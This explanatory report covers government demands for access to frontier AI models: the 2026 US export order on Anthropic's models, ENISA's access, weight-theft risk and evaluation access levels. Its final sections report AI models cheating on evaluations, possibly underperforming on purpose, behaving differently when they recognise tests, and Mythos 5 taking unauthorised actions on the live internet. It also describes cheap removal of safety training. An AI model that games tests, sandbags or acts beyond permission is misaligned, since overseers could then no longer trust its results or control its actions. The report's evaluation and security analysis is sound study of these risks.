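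The documents support 12 June as the date of the first letter, though Mayer Brown's account is inconsistent. It gives 12 June but also places the department's second letter, of 26 June, one week after the first, which would mean 19 June. The copy described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) is dated 12 June. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day and said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Four members of Congress were already asking about the letter on 18 June.

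The second letter allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organisations were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, so ENISA still had no access.

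The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and that it would step up its talks with the company, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

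### What delayed ENISA's access?

More than 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and Regnier's confirmation, but the American ban lasted only 18 of them. Negotiations over how far ENISA could use the model took up much of the remaining time, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The US government remained involved after the ban ended. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more partners, including international ones. Nobody has published evidence of whether American officials approved ENISA's access, delayed it or left the decision to Anthropic.

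OpenAI moved much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had the model within about a week. OpenAI had something of a head start, because it had offered the Commission access to an earlier model in May and the two sides had four months to get used to working together. It also had a commercial reason to cooperate while its rival was in trouble with Brussels. Still, a large American developer was able to give an EU agency a model with strong hacking abilities without months of bargaining.

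Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, or whether it came with extra safeguards. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already the latest version in September.

It is also unclear whether EU law changed the outcome. The Commission gained its power to demand access on 2 August, and ENISA had the model within six weeks. Anthropic may have preferred to settle before it received a formal order. But it had made its offer two months before the Commission had that power, and the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the final agreement. The AI Act gives the power to inspect models to the Commission, not ENISA, and as far as the public record shows, Anthropic gave ENISA access voluntarily. The Next Web nonetheless presents the case as an early example of the Act at work.

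Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on voluntary agreements, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. A good relationship with the developer gave Britain earlier access but no protection from the American government, whose order applied to the institute's foreign staff as much as to ENISA's.

### How the American order worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports through a published list of sensitive goods, software and technology, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The order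 to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia but no EU member. The members of Congress who wrote on 18 June asked what evidence there was of such a risk, and whether the department had held the consultation the first power requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

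The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreigners. Under the June order, showing the model to a Greek engineer on a work visa in San Francisco was therefore an export to Greece.

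The same rule complicates inspections. A European official who flies to California to examine a model's weights is a foreign national too, and letting the official see them may count as an export even if the weights never leave the building. Testing on the developer's premises protects the developer's copy, but it doesn't exempt the inspection from the home government's law.

#### Is using a model an export?

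The weakest part of the order was its treatment of ordinary use. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told exporters that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, design or code. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

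The department's best response is probably that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers of another, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the possibility of extraction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

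*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a narrower theory. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. That could justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

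Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The legal doubts were little help to Anthropic at the time. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company complied within hours and negotiated.

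#### Was Europe the target?

*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that several French politicians misread the order when they said it proved that Washington could switch off Europe's technology at will. American officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they used export law, which applies to foreigners, because it was the only quick tool they had. In the 1990s the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans could use it freely at home.

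This explains the first letter well but the second less well, because by then the government could have named allied agencies in the annex but chose only American organisations. A host government would be unwise to base its plans on either reading, since its hospitals and banks lose the model whatever the motive.

### Can a developer give its weights to a foreign regulator?

Export law applies much more clearly to model weights than to chatbot access. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

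For a few months in early 2025, US export rules directly covered model weights. A rule that the Biden administration issued that January required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to any country. BIS would presume against approval except for a list of allies, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Belgium was on the list but Greece was not, so a developer could have expected permission to send its weights to the Commission in Brussels but a refusal for ENISA in Athens.

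The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the entry for weights (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

As of early December, no entry on the American control list specifically covers model weights. Unlisted technology normally needs a licence only for embargoed countries, banned recipients and certain military or intelligence uses, so an American developer could probably give its weights to the European Commission without a US licence. The table compares this situation with one in which BIS has sent a letter like the one of 12 June.

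| What the host government wants | Ordinary rules, December 2026 | After a letter like that of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | No licence, unless a report contains controlled technical details | Probably the same |
| An API account | No licence, on BIS's long-standing view of remote access | Licence required |
| White-box access at the developer's American office | Probably a deemed export, but usually no licence | Licence required |
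| A copy of the weights | An export, but usually no licence | Licence required |

BIS can move a company from the middle column to the right-hand column in an afternoon, and it would have strong reasons to do so if it learned that a frontier model's weights were about to leave the country. Insurance Journal reported in June that U.S. officials worried about adversaries stealing weights. A developer might also hesitate because the Commerce Department could argue that its existing controls on hacking tools cover a model able to write attack software. The unpublished framework for early access to American models may contain further limits on sharing with foreign governments.

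American export law would also apply to the copy abroad. If the Commission passed it to a laboratory in another country, that would be a re-export and could need a separate licence. These rules generally do not cover weights that a developer has already published, so the conflict concerns closed models.

A regulator that obtains weights also needs chips to run them, and the United States controls the export of those too. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. The Malaysian government might therefore find it easiest to run an American model in an American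 company's data centre, which would defeat part of the purpose of having a copy.

### The conflict over TikTok's algorithm

In the dispute over TikTok, the United States was the host government and China was the home government. TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company. The app owed much of its success to its recommendation algorithm, the software that picks each user's next video. American officials feared that China could use the algorithm to influence what Americans saw. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed Chinese permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

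That first American attempt stalled in the courts, and the Biden administration negotiated for years without a settlement. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok from American app stores unless ByteDance gave up control by 19 January 2025. The law barred the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance to run the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance told an American court that China would not allow it to sell that algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. Trump returned to office on 20 January and postponed enforcement several times.

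The two governments settled the matter in talks that also covered tariffs. In September 2025 a Chinese official said their outline agreement included a licence for the algorithm. A new American company took over on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance holds 19.9%. The new company retrains the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's American data centres. ByteDance licensed the technology instead of selling it, and kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses.

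Each government got part of what it wanted. The United States has a local company in charge of a copy of the algorithm that it can inspect, and China established that the algorithm could not leave China without its consent. Some members of Congress doubted that a licence from ByteDance complied with the law's ban on cooperation, but the administration declared that it did.

The same arrangement could work for model weights. A developer could keep ownership and, with its home government's approval, license a local custodian to run a copy. But the two most powerful governments in the world took almost five and a half years to agree on it, and the US government could threaten to shut down an app with around 170 million users. The EU had no comparable threat to make over Mythos, which was not on general sale.

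### What a company can do when two laws conflict

An American developer's safest course is to apply for a licence. BIS normally has to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though it can pause this period while it waits for information. The Commission sets its own deadline for each access request, so the developer would probably need an extension. The application at least gives the developer proof that it tried to comply. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, for example on where the regulator keeps the weights and when it deletes them.

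Negotiation may be faster than a formal application. HSF Kramer (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experience that cooperating with the government can bring quicker results than suing it. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, but it had to make concessions. It promised to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and the department reserved the right to bring the controls back, as Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic will have these promises to keep when a foreign regulator next asks it for deep access.

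The company can also offer the host less than it asked for. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 but not version 5.1 may be an example. During the June ban, Anthropic could still have offered its older models, which the order did not cover, or its written evaluations. A home-government body such as CAISI could also run the host's tests and pass on the results. That would help with a question such as whether a model can design a weapon, but it would be useless to a host that suspects the home government of planting a backdoor.

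A company can also leave the market. In June the American order had the same effect in Europe, though Anthropic had not decided to leave. If the home government bans all foreign use, the model is no longer on sale in the host country, and the host has little left to withhold. The two governments' laws therefore conflict mainly when the home government allows ordinary sales but forbids deeper access, and a demand for weights would probably create that situation. A company that then withdrew could still owe a fine for refusing access while it was selling there.

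The last option is to break one of the laws. The EU could fine a large provider billions of euros and take its model off the market. American export law carries smaller fines for most violations, but a person who wilfully breaks it faces up to 20 years in prison, and the government can bar a company from exporting at all. An American developer also has most of its staff and much of its computing equipment within reach of American courts, so it would almost certainly obey Washington. The AI Act has no express exception for a provider in this position, though the Commission could take the conflict into account when setting the fine. A heavy fine would mainly put pressure on the American government at the company's expense.

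Governments have resolved a similar conflict before. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company fought the order up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the case in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which required American companies to produce data they hold abroad but also allowed agreements with other governments. The first agreement, with Britain, took effect in October 2022. It lets British investigators request certain data directly from American companies, and American law no longer bars the companies from complying.

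A comparable agreement on AI could specify which regulators may examine each other's models, what kinds of access they may have and what security they must provide. In June 2026, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to deepen fears of a security gap between member countries and others.

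## How much does compelled disclosure raise the risk of theft and spread?

In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Trump administration to consider how to protect model weights from China and other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal. A host government that takes a copy of the weights gives thieves a second target. How much risk this adds depends on what the files can be used for, how well the developer guards them, and how soon anyone can download an equally capable model.

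### What are stolen weights worth?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, ban those who abuse it and fix safeguards that fail. It permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Theft has the same effect, except that the thief may keep the copy private and the developer may not know of the theft.

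A thief can run the model without its accompanying filters, and can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A thief can also study the stolen copy to find weaknesses in the public service, which runs on the same weights.

A rival laboratory that stole a leading model would save the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop one, and could use the stolen model to train its own. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six companies based in China of copying the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by collecting their answers on a large scale. These companies would gain less from stealing the weights than a laboratory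 starting from nothing, but they would no longer depend on accounts that the developer can close or on answers that its filters let through.

A thief who steals the weights still needs chips to run them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, barely fits in the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which a well-funded criminal group could rent. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre, so a stolen frontier model is worth more to a state than to a gang. A thief also can't learn from the weights how to train a successor, so the copy loses value as other developers release better models.

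### What would code and test reports reveal?

Training know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across many places, according to RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 ways to steal it and noted that a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker recounted how a Google employee took more than 500 documents on chip design.

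Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, as the main defence, dividing knowledge of the training methods so that each employee sees only what the job requires. An inspector who wants to understand how a company trains its models has to see several parts of that knowledge together, so a code inspection weakens this defence even if no file leaves the building. A thief would still need chips and skilled engineers to use the methods, so stolen training code mainly helps another laboratory.

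The transcripts in a full report of dangerous capabilities can help people with far fewer resources. Once exposed, a fact about a pathogen stays exposed, even if the developer repairs the safeguards in its hosted model.

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). An evaluation report containing such a discovery could be more dangerous than the model's weights, because a thief would not have to run the model to find the result again. Even a request for documents therefore needs strict security if the documents contain such a discovery.

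### How well do developers guard their models?

The usual scale for model security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
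| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The methods involve people and buildings as well as computers. RAND judged that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

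More than two years later, the leading developers have not reached SL4. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

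Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the exact rating, but Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4. It considered its safeguards unable to handle sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, and added that no other frontier developer met the standard either.

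Less powerful intruders have also succeeded. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. In April Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside companies had been using its models without permission. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was on its own servers.

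Work on stronger protection is at an early stage. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for data centres meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. More than 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, government and elsewhere are contributing to the effort, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

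### Could a regulator match that protection?

A regulator has one advantage over a developer because it needs the model only for tests. Rosen said that better security would require companies to cut systems off from outside networks and let fewer employees see sensitive material, which could slow their work. A regulator has no customers to serve and no next model to build, so it can keep the weights on an isolated machine that only a few people may use. Some governments also have secure buildings, vetted staff and intelligence about who is trying to break in.

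But most AI regulators are civilian agencies without such facilities. They would have to buy enough chips to run a frontier model and find people who can operate them securely. The EU's rules do not yet specify how the Commission would store weights, and its evaluation unit had 36 people in August.

Even experienced government testers can have accidents. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The incident was a failure to contain the model, not a theft, and it means that a custodian has to guard against both.

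#### What has happened to other secrets that governments held?

The closest precedent is a breach at the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator. Pfizer and BioNTech had to give the agency confidential documents to get their Covid-19 vaccine approved. In December 2020 it announced that intruders had accessed some of them. The companies said nobody had broken into their systems. Some of the material appeared online the next month, and the agency said the leakers had altered some of the leaked emails in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

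In January 2024 intruders got into a system at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which advises other organisations on how to prevent such break-ins. Chemical plants used the system to submit their security plans and lists of weak points. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken the files but could not rule out that they had seen them.

Intelligence agencies have far stronger defences, but they have also lost dangerous software. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the NSA. Attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, and again a month later in NotPetya, which caused more than $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. No equivalent fix would work on stolen weights, because the thief controls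 the machine they run on.

In 2016, a CIA employee stole the agency's hacking tools. Internal reviewers estimated that he took up to 34 terabytes of data, the size of 34 copies of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The reviewers concluded that the CIA might still not have known if the data had gone secretly to a foreign state.

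These cases show that a company can protect its own systems well and still lose its secrets through a regulator, and that even an agency built to keep secrets can lose a file as large as a frontier model. They can't be used to estimate how often government custodians fail, because nobody reports on the agencies that kept their secrets, and some thefts remain undiscovered.

### How does the risk grow with each copy?

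Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of a breach every year, independently of the others. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. Over five years, one custodian's chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. For ten custodians, the same period covers 50 custodian-years, so the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

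| Who holds a copy | Chance of at least one breach in five years |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 9.6% |
| The developer and one regulator | 18% |
| Ten custodians | 64% |
| Ten custodians, with half of each one's risk coming from events that hit them all | 42% |
| Ten custodians that always fail together | 9.6% |
| The developer and a regulator with a 10% yearly risk | 47% |
| The developer and a regulator with a 0.5% yearly risk | 12% |

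Breaches are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten custodians use the same security software, one flaw can expose them all. For a given risk at each custodian, this lowers the chance of at least one breach, because breaches tend to happen together. But sharing software may also raise the risk at each custodian, since an attacker who finds one flaw can try it on all ten.

Differences in security matter even more. A regulator with a 10% yearly risk of theft adds about as much risk as five custodians with a 2% risk each, while a very secure regulator adds little. A thief who needs only one copy will look for the weakest custodian. A regulator that holds weights from several developers is also a more attractive target than any one of them, so its risk may be higher than its security alone would suggest.

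The added risk also depends on who the thief is, which a single percentage doesn't show. If a foreign intelligence service can already steal the weights from the developer, a second copy makes the theft easier but doesn't give the service anything it couldn't already get. But if a developer at SL3, which should be able to keep out crime syndicates, gives a copy to a regulator at SL2, those syndicates could steal the model for the first time. Host governments can therefore fairly say that developers exaggerate the added danger from the most capable states, but that doesn't justify protecting the model less well than the developer does.

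### Does the harm from a leak fade?

Defenders of disclosure can reply that stolen weights soon lose their value, because developers of open models publish something similar within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap, calculating how long ago a publicly available closed model reached the score of today's best open model. Other estimates appear in *Open-weight models*, a collection from the AI research group Epoch AI, and in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by AISI and Barry, covers only the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

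| Source | Date | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days; 177 days for the best American open model |

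The reply is a strong objection to the five-year figures. If a model stays ahead of open models for six months, the chance that at least one of ten custodians loses it in that time is only 9.6%, the same as for one custodian over five years. But a government that demands every new release always has a current model, so the five-year figures describe its chance of losing at least one model while that model is still at the frontier.

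The gap between published models also understates how far ahead a stolen one could be. American companies often spend months testing a model before releasing it, and their unreleased models are very likely much better than the leading Chinese ones, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a stronger model it had no plans to release. A government that obtained weights before release would be guarding a model with a longer lead than the table suggests. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* suggests that it is almost twice as large on private tests.

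A model can also be close to the frontier on general scores but far behind in the most dangerous skills. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its weights. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed all 41 tasks at the highest level of severity, at which an attacker can take over the target, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

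For many crimes, though, an attacker has little reason to steal a frontier model because a free one is good enough. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that open models trail on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks but are often still capable enough to cause concern.

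#### When do a few months matter?

A head start of months matters most when defenders are using it. AISI describes the gap as time for them to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defends open models by arguing that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Even if Delangue is right about open models, his argument doesn't apply to a secret theft, because defenders don't get the stolen model.

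Encryption is a harder case. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. If a stolen model let one of them break the encryption three months before an equally good open model was released, that release would not help the data's owners, who would have had three months less to change their encryption. A biological attack could not be undone either. A laboratory could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research, and some of the advantage would then carry over into its next model.

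The argument that harm fades is therefore strongest for commercial losses. A developer whose weights are stolen loses some sales for a few months, but the people harmed by a single successful attack may never recover what they lost.

### What if the host government misuses its copy?

The custodian calculation covers only breaches, but a government can also pass the weights on deliberately. It might give them to a local AI company, as critics of China's joint ventures would expect, or to its own intelligence service.

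China's rules on software flaws show how the second route can work. Since September 2021, companies that make or supply network products in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The stated purpose is to get the flaws fixed. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including China's main civilian intelligence service. A company that complies with this safety rule can therefore also be supplying material for espionage.

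Frontier weights would give an intelligence service a hacking tool that the developer could not monitor or switch off. Police could use the same model to search citizens' messages, which a developer may forbid its customers to do. A government can already do some of this with an open model, so it would gain mainly from what the closed model does better.

The developer would struggle to detect such misuse. It might recognise its model if a local company sold a service that behaved similarly, but not if an agency ran the copy on a classified network. Confidentiality laws help where courts can enforce them against the government. Even then, exceptions for national security may let one agency obtain what another promised to protect. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with some foreign regulators. A later government may change the law while it still holds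 the copy.

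## How much access does a safety evaluation need, and can it be given without a copy?

A government can avoid the risks of holding a copy if it can learn what it needs without one. None of the usual safety tests requires the tester to own the weights, because the tests can run on a machine that belongs to the developer. How much the tester must be able to see and change depends on what the test is meant to find out.

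| Question | Access that can answer it | Main weakness of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the public product give dangerous help? | An API account | Finding nothing proves little |
| What could the model do if someone removed its safeguards? | A version without safeguards, with the filters off | Depends on the testers' skill and time |
| Did the model do its best, and did it cheat? | Its visible reasoning; permission to retrain it | The model may not write down everything it works out |
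| Does it have a hidden behaviour? | Sometimes an API; otherwise its internals | No method is reliable yet |
| Would the developer notice if its own AI agents misbehaved? | The developer's monitoring systems, records and staff | The systems change quickly |
| Is the public using the model that officials tested? | Signed reports from the servers, or a statistical comparison | May miss changes to filters and instructions |

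Showing that a model is dangerous takes much less access than showing that it is safe. A tester with an ordinary account can prove that a model is able to write an attack by getting it to write one that works, but a failed attempt proves little. A September correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that seeing no failures in the company's own tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

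Visible reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, is the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. Developers usually show customers only a summary, so an evaluator has to ask for the original.

### Three levels of access

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only inputs and outputs will miss failures they could find with access to the model's internals. They added that developers could provide this access without handing over the weights. Debate has since shifted to how much access each model's evaluation requires, but practice has changed slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that outside testers often still had only API access, rarely for more than a few weeks before launch.

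Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, including to a version without safeguards; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Retraining on the testers' own data; the probability of each next piece of text | Activations and gradients; direct access to the filters |
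| Information | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, how its safeguards perform | The developer's test methods in detail | Full test reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Even Level 1 gives testers much more than a customer gets. Level 2 also makes rare answers easier to detect and measure. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can often estimate how likely that answer is from far fewer runs. Retraining also helps, because a little practice on a task can bring out an ability that clever questions did not.

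The 20 days come from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes that as long enough for most evaluations. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers can run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Extra documents don't help much, because testers have little time to read them. But a developer may keep changing the model during a long evaluation and then release a different version from the one tested.

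Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" today and Level 3 more experimental. Developers have already offered most parts of Level 2 to someone, though not all together, and can provide them through an API. For Level 3, the evidence that access to a model's internals helps comes mainly from open models, and as of January 2026 the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed one.

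The three levels are based on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. Nobody has compared evaluations of the same frontier model at all three levels, so the levels are a better guide to what a government can reasonably ask for than to how much each step would improve safety.

### What deeper access has changed

METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It had little time, used only simple software to let the model act as an agent, and expected more effort to bring out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR warned that o3 might have underperformed on purpose, and also said it lacked information about the model that was important for interpreting the results, as Uuk notes.

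Four months later, OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning, and METR had another AI system search it for signs of trouble. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR could not have drawn that conclusion about o3. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though METR had to take the answers largely on trust.

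A model's visible reasoning does not conclusively show whether it underperformed on purpose, because the model may not write down why it did badly. In a 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Neither studying the models' answers nor examining their internals worked reliably. Retraining brought out the hidden ability most consistently, but it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, which makes the result hard to interpret. A government worried about deliberate underperformance therefore has good reason to ask for permission to retrain a test version, which it can do on the developer's machines.

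Access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals changed how to interpret a good test result. Apollo saw little deception from the model but worried that it had recognised the tests. When Anthropic's own researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside evaluator with only API access could have raised the same suspicion but could not have run that experiment.

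By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. All of this still falls within Level 1 of Charnock and colleagues' scheme, except possibly the time allowed, which METR did not state.

METR wanted to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these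 figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

More access to the model would not have fixed the test. METR also said that no test before release can show whether models are becoming better behaved or merely better at avoiding the developer's monitoring. It said evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to determine that.

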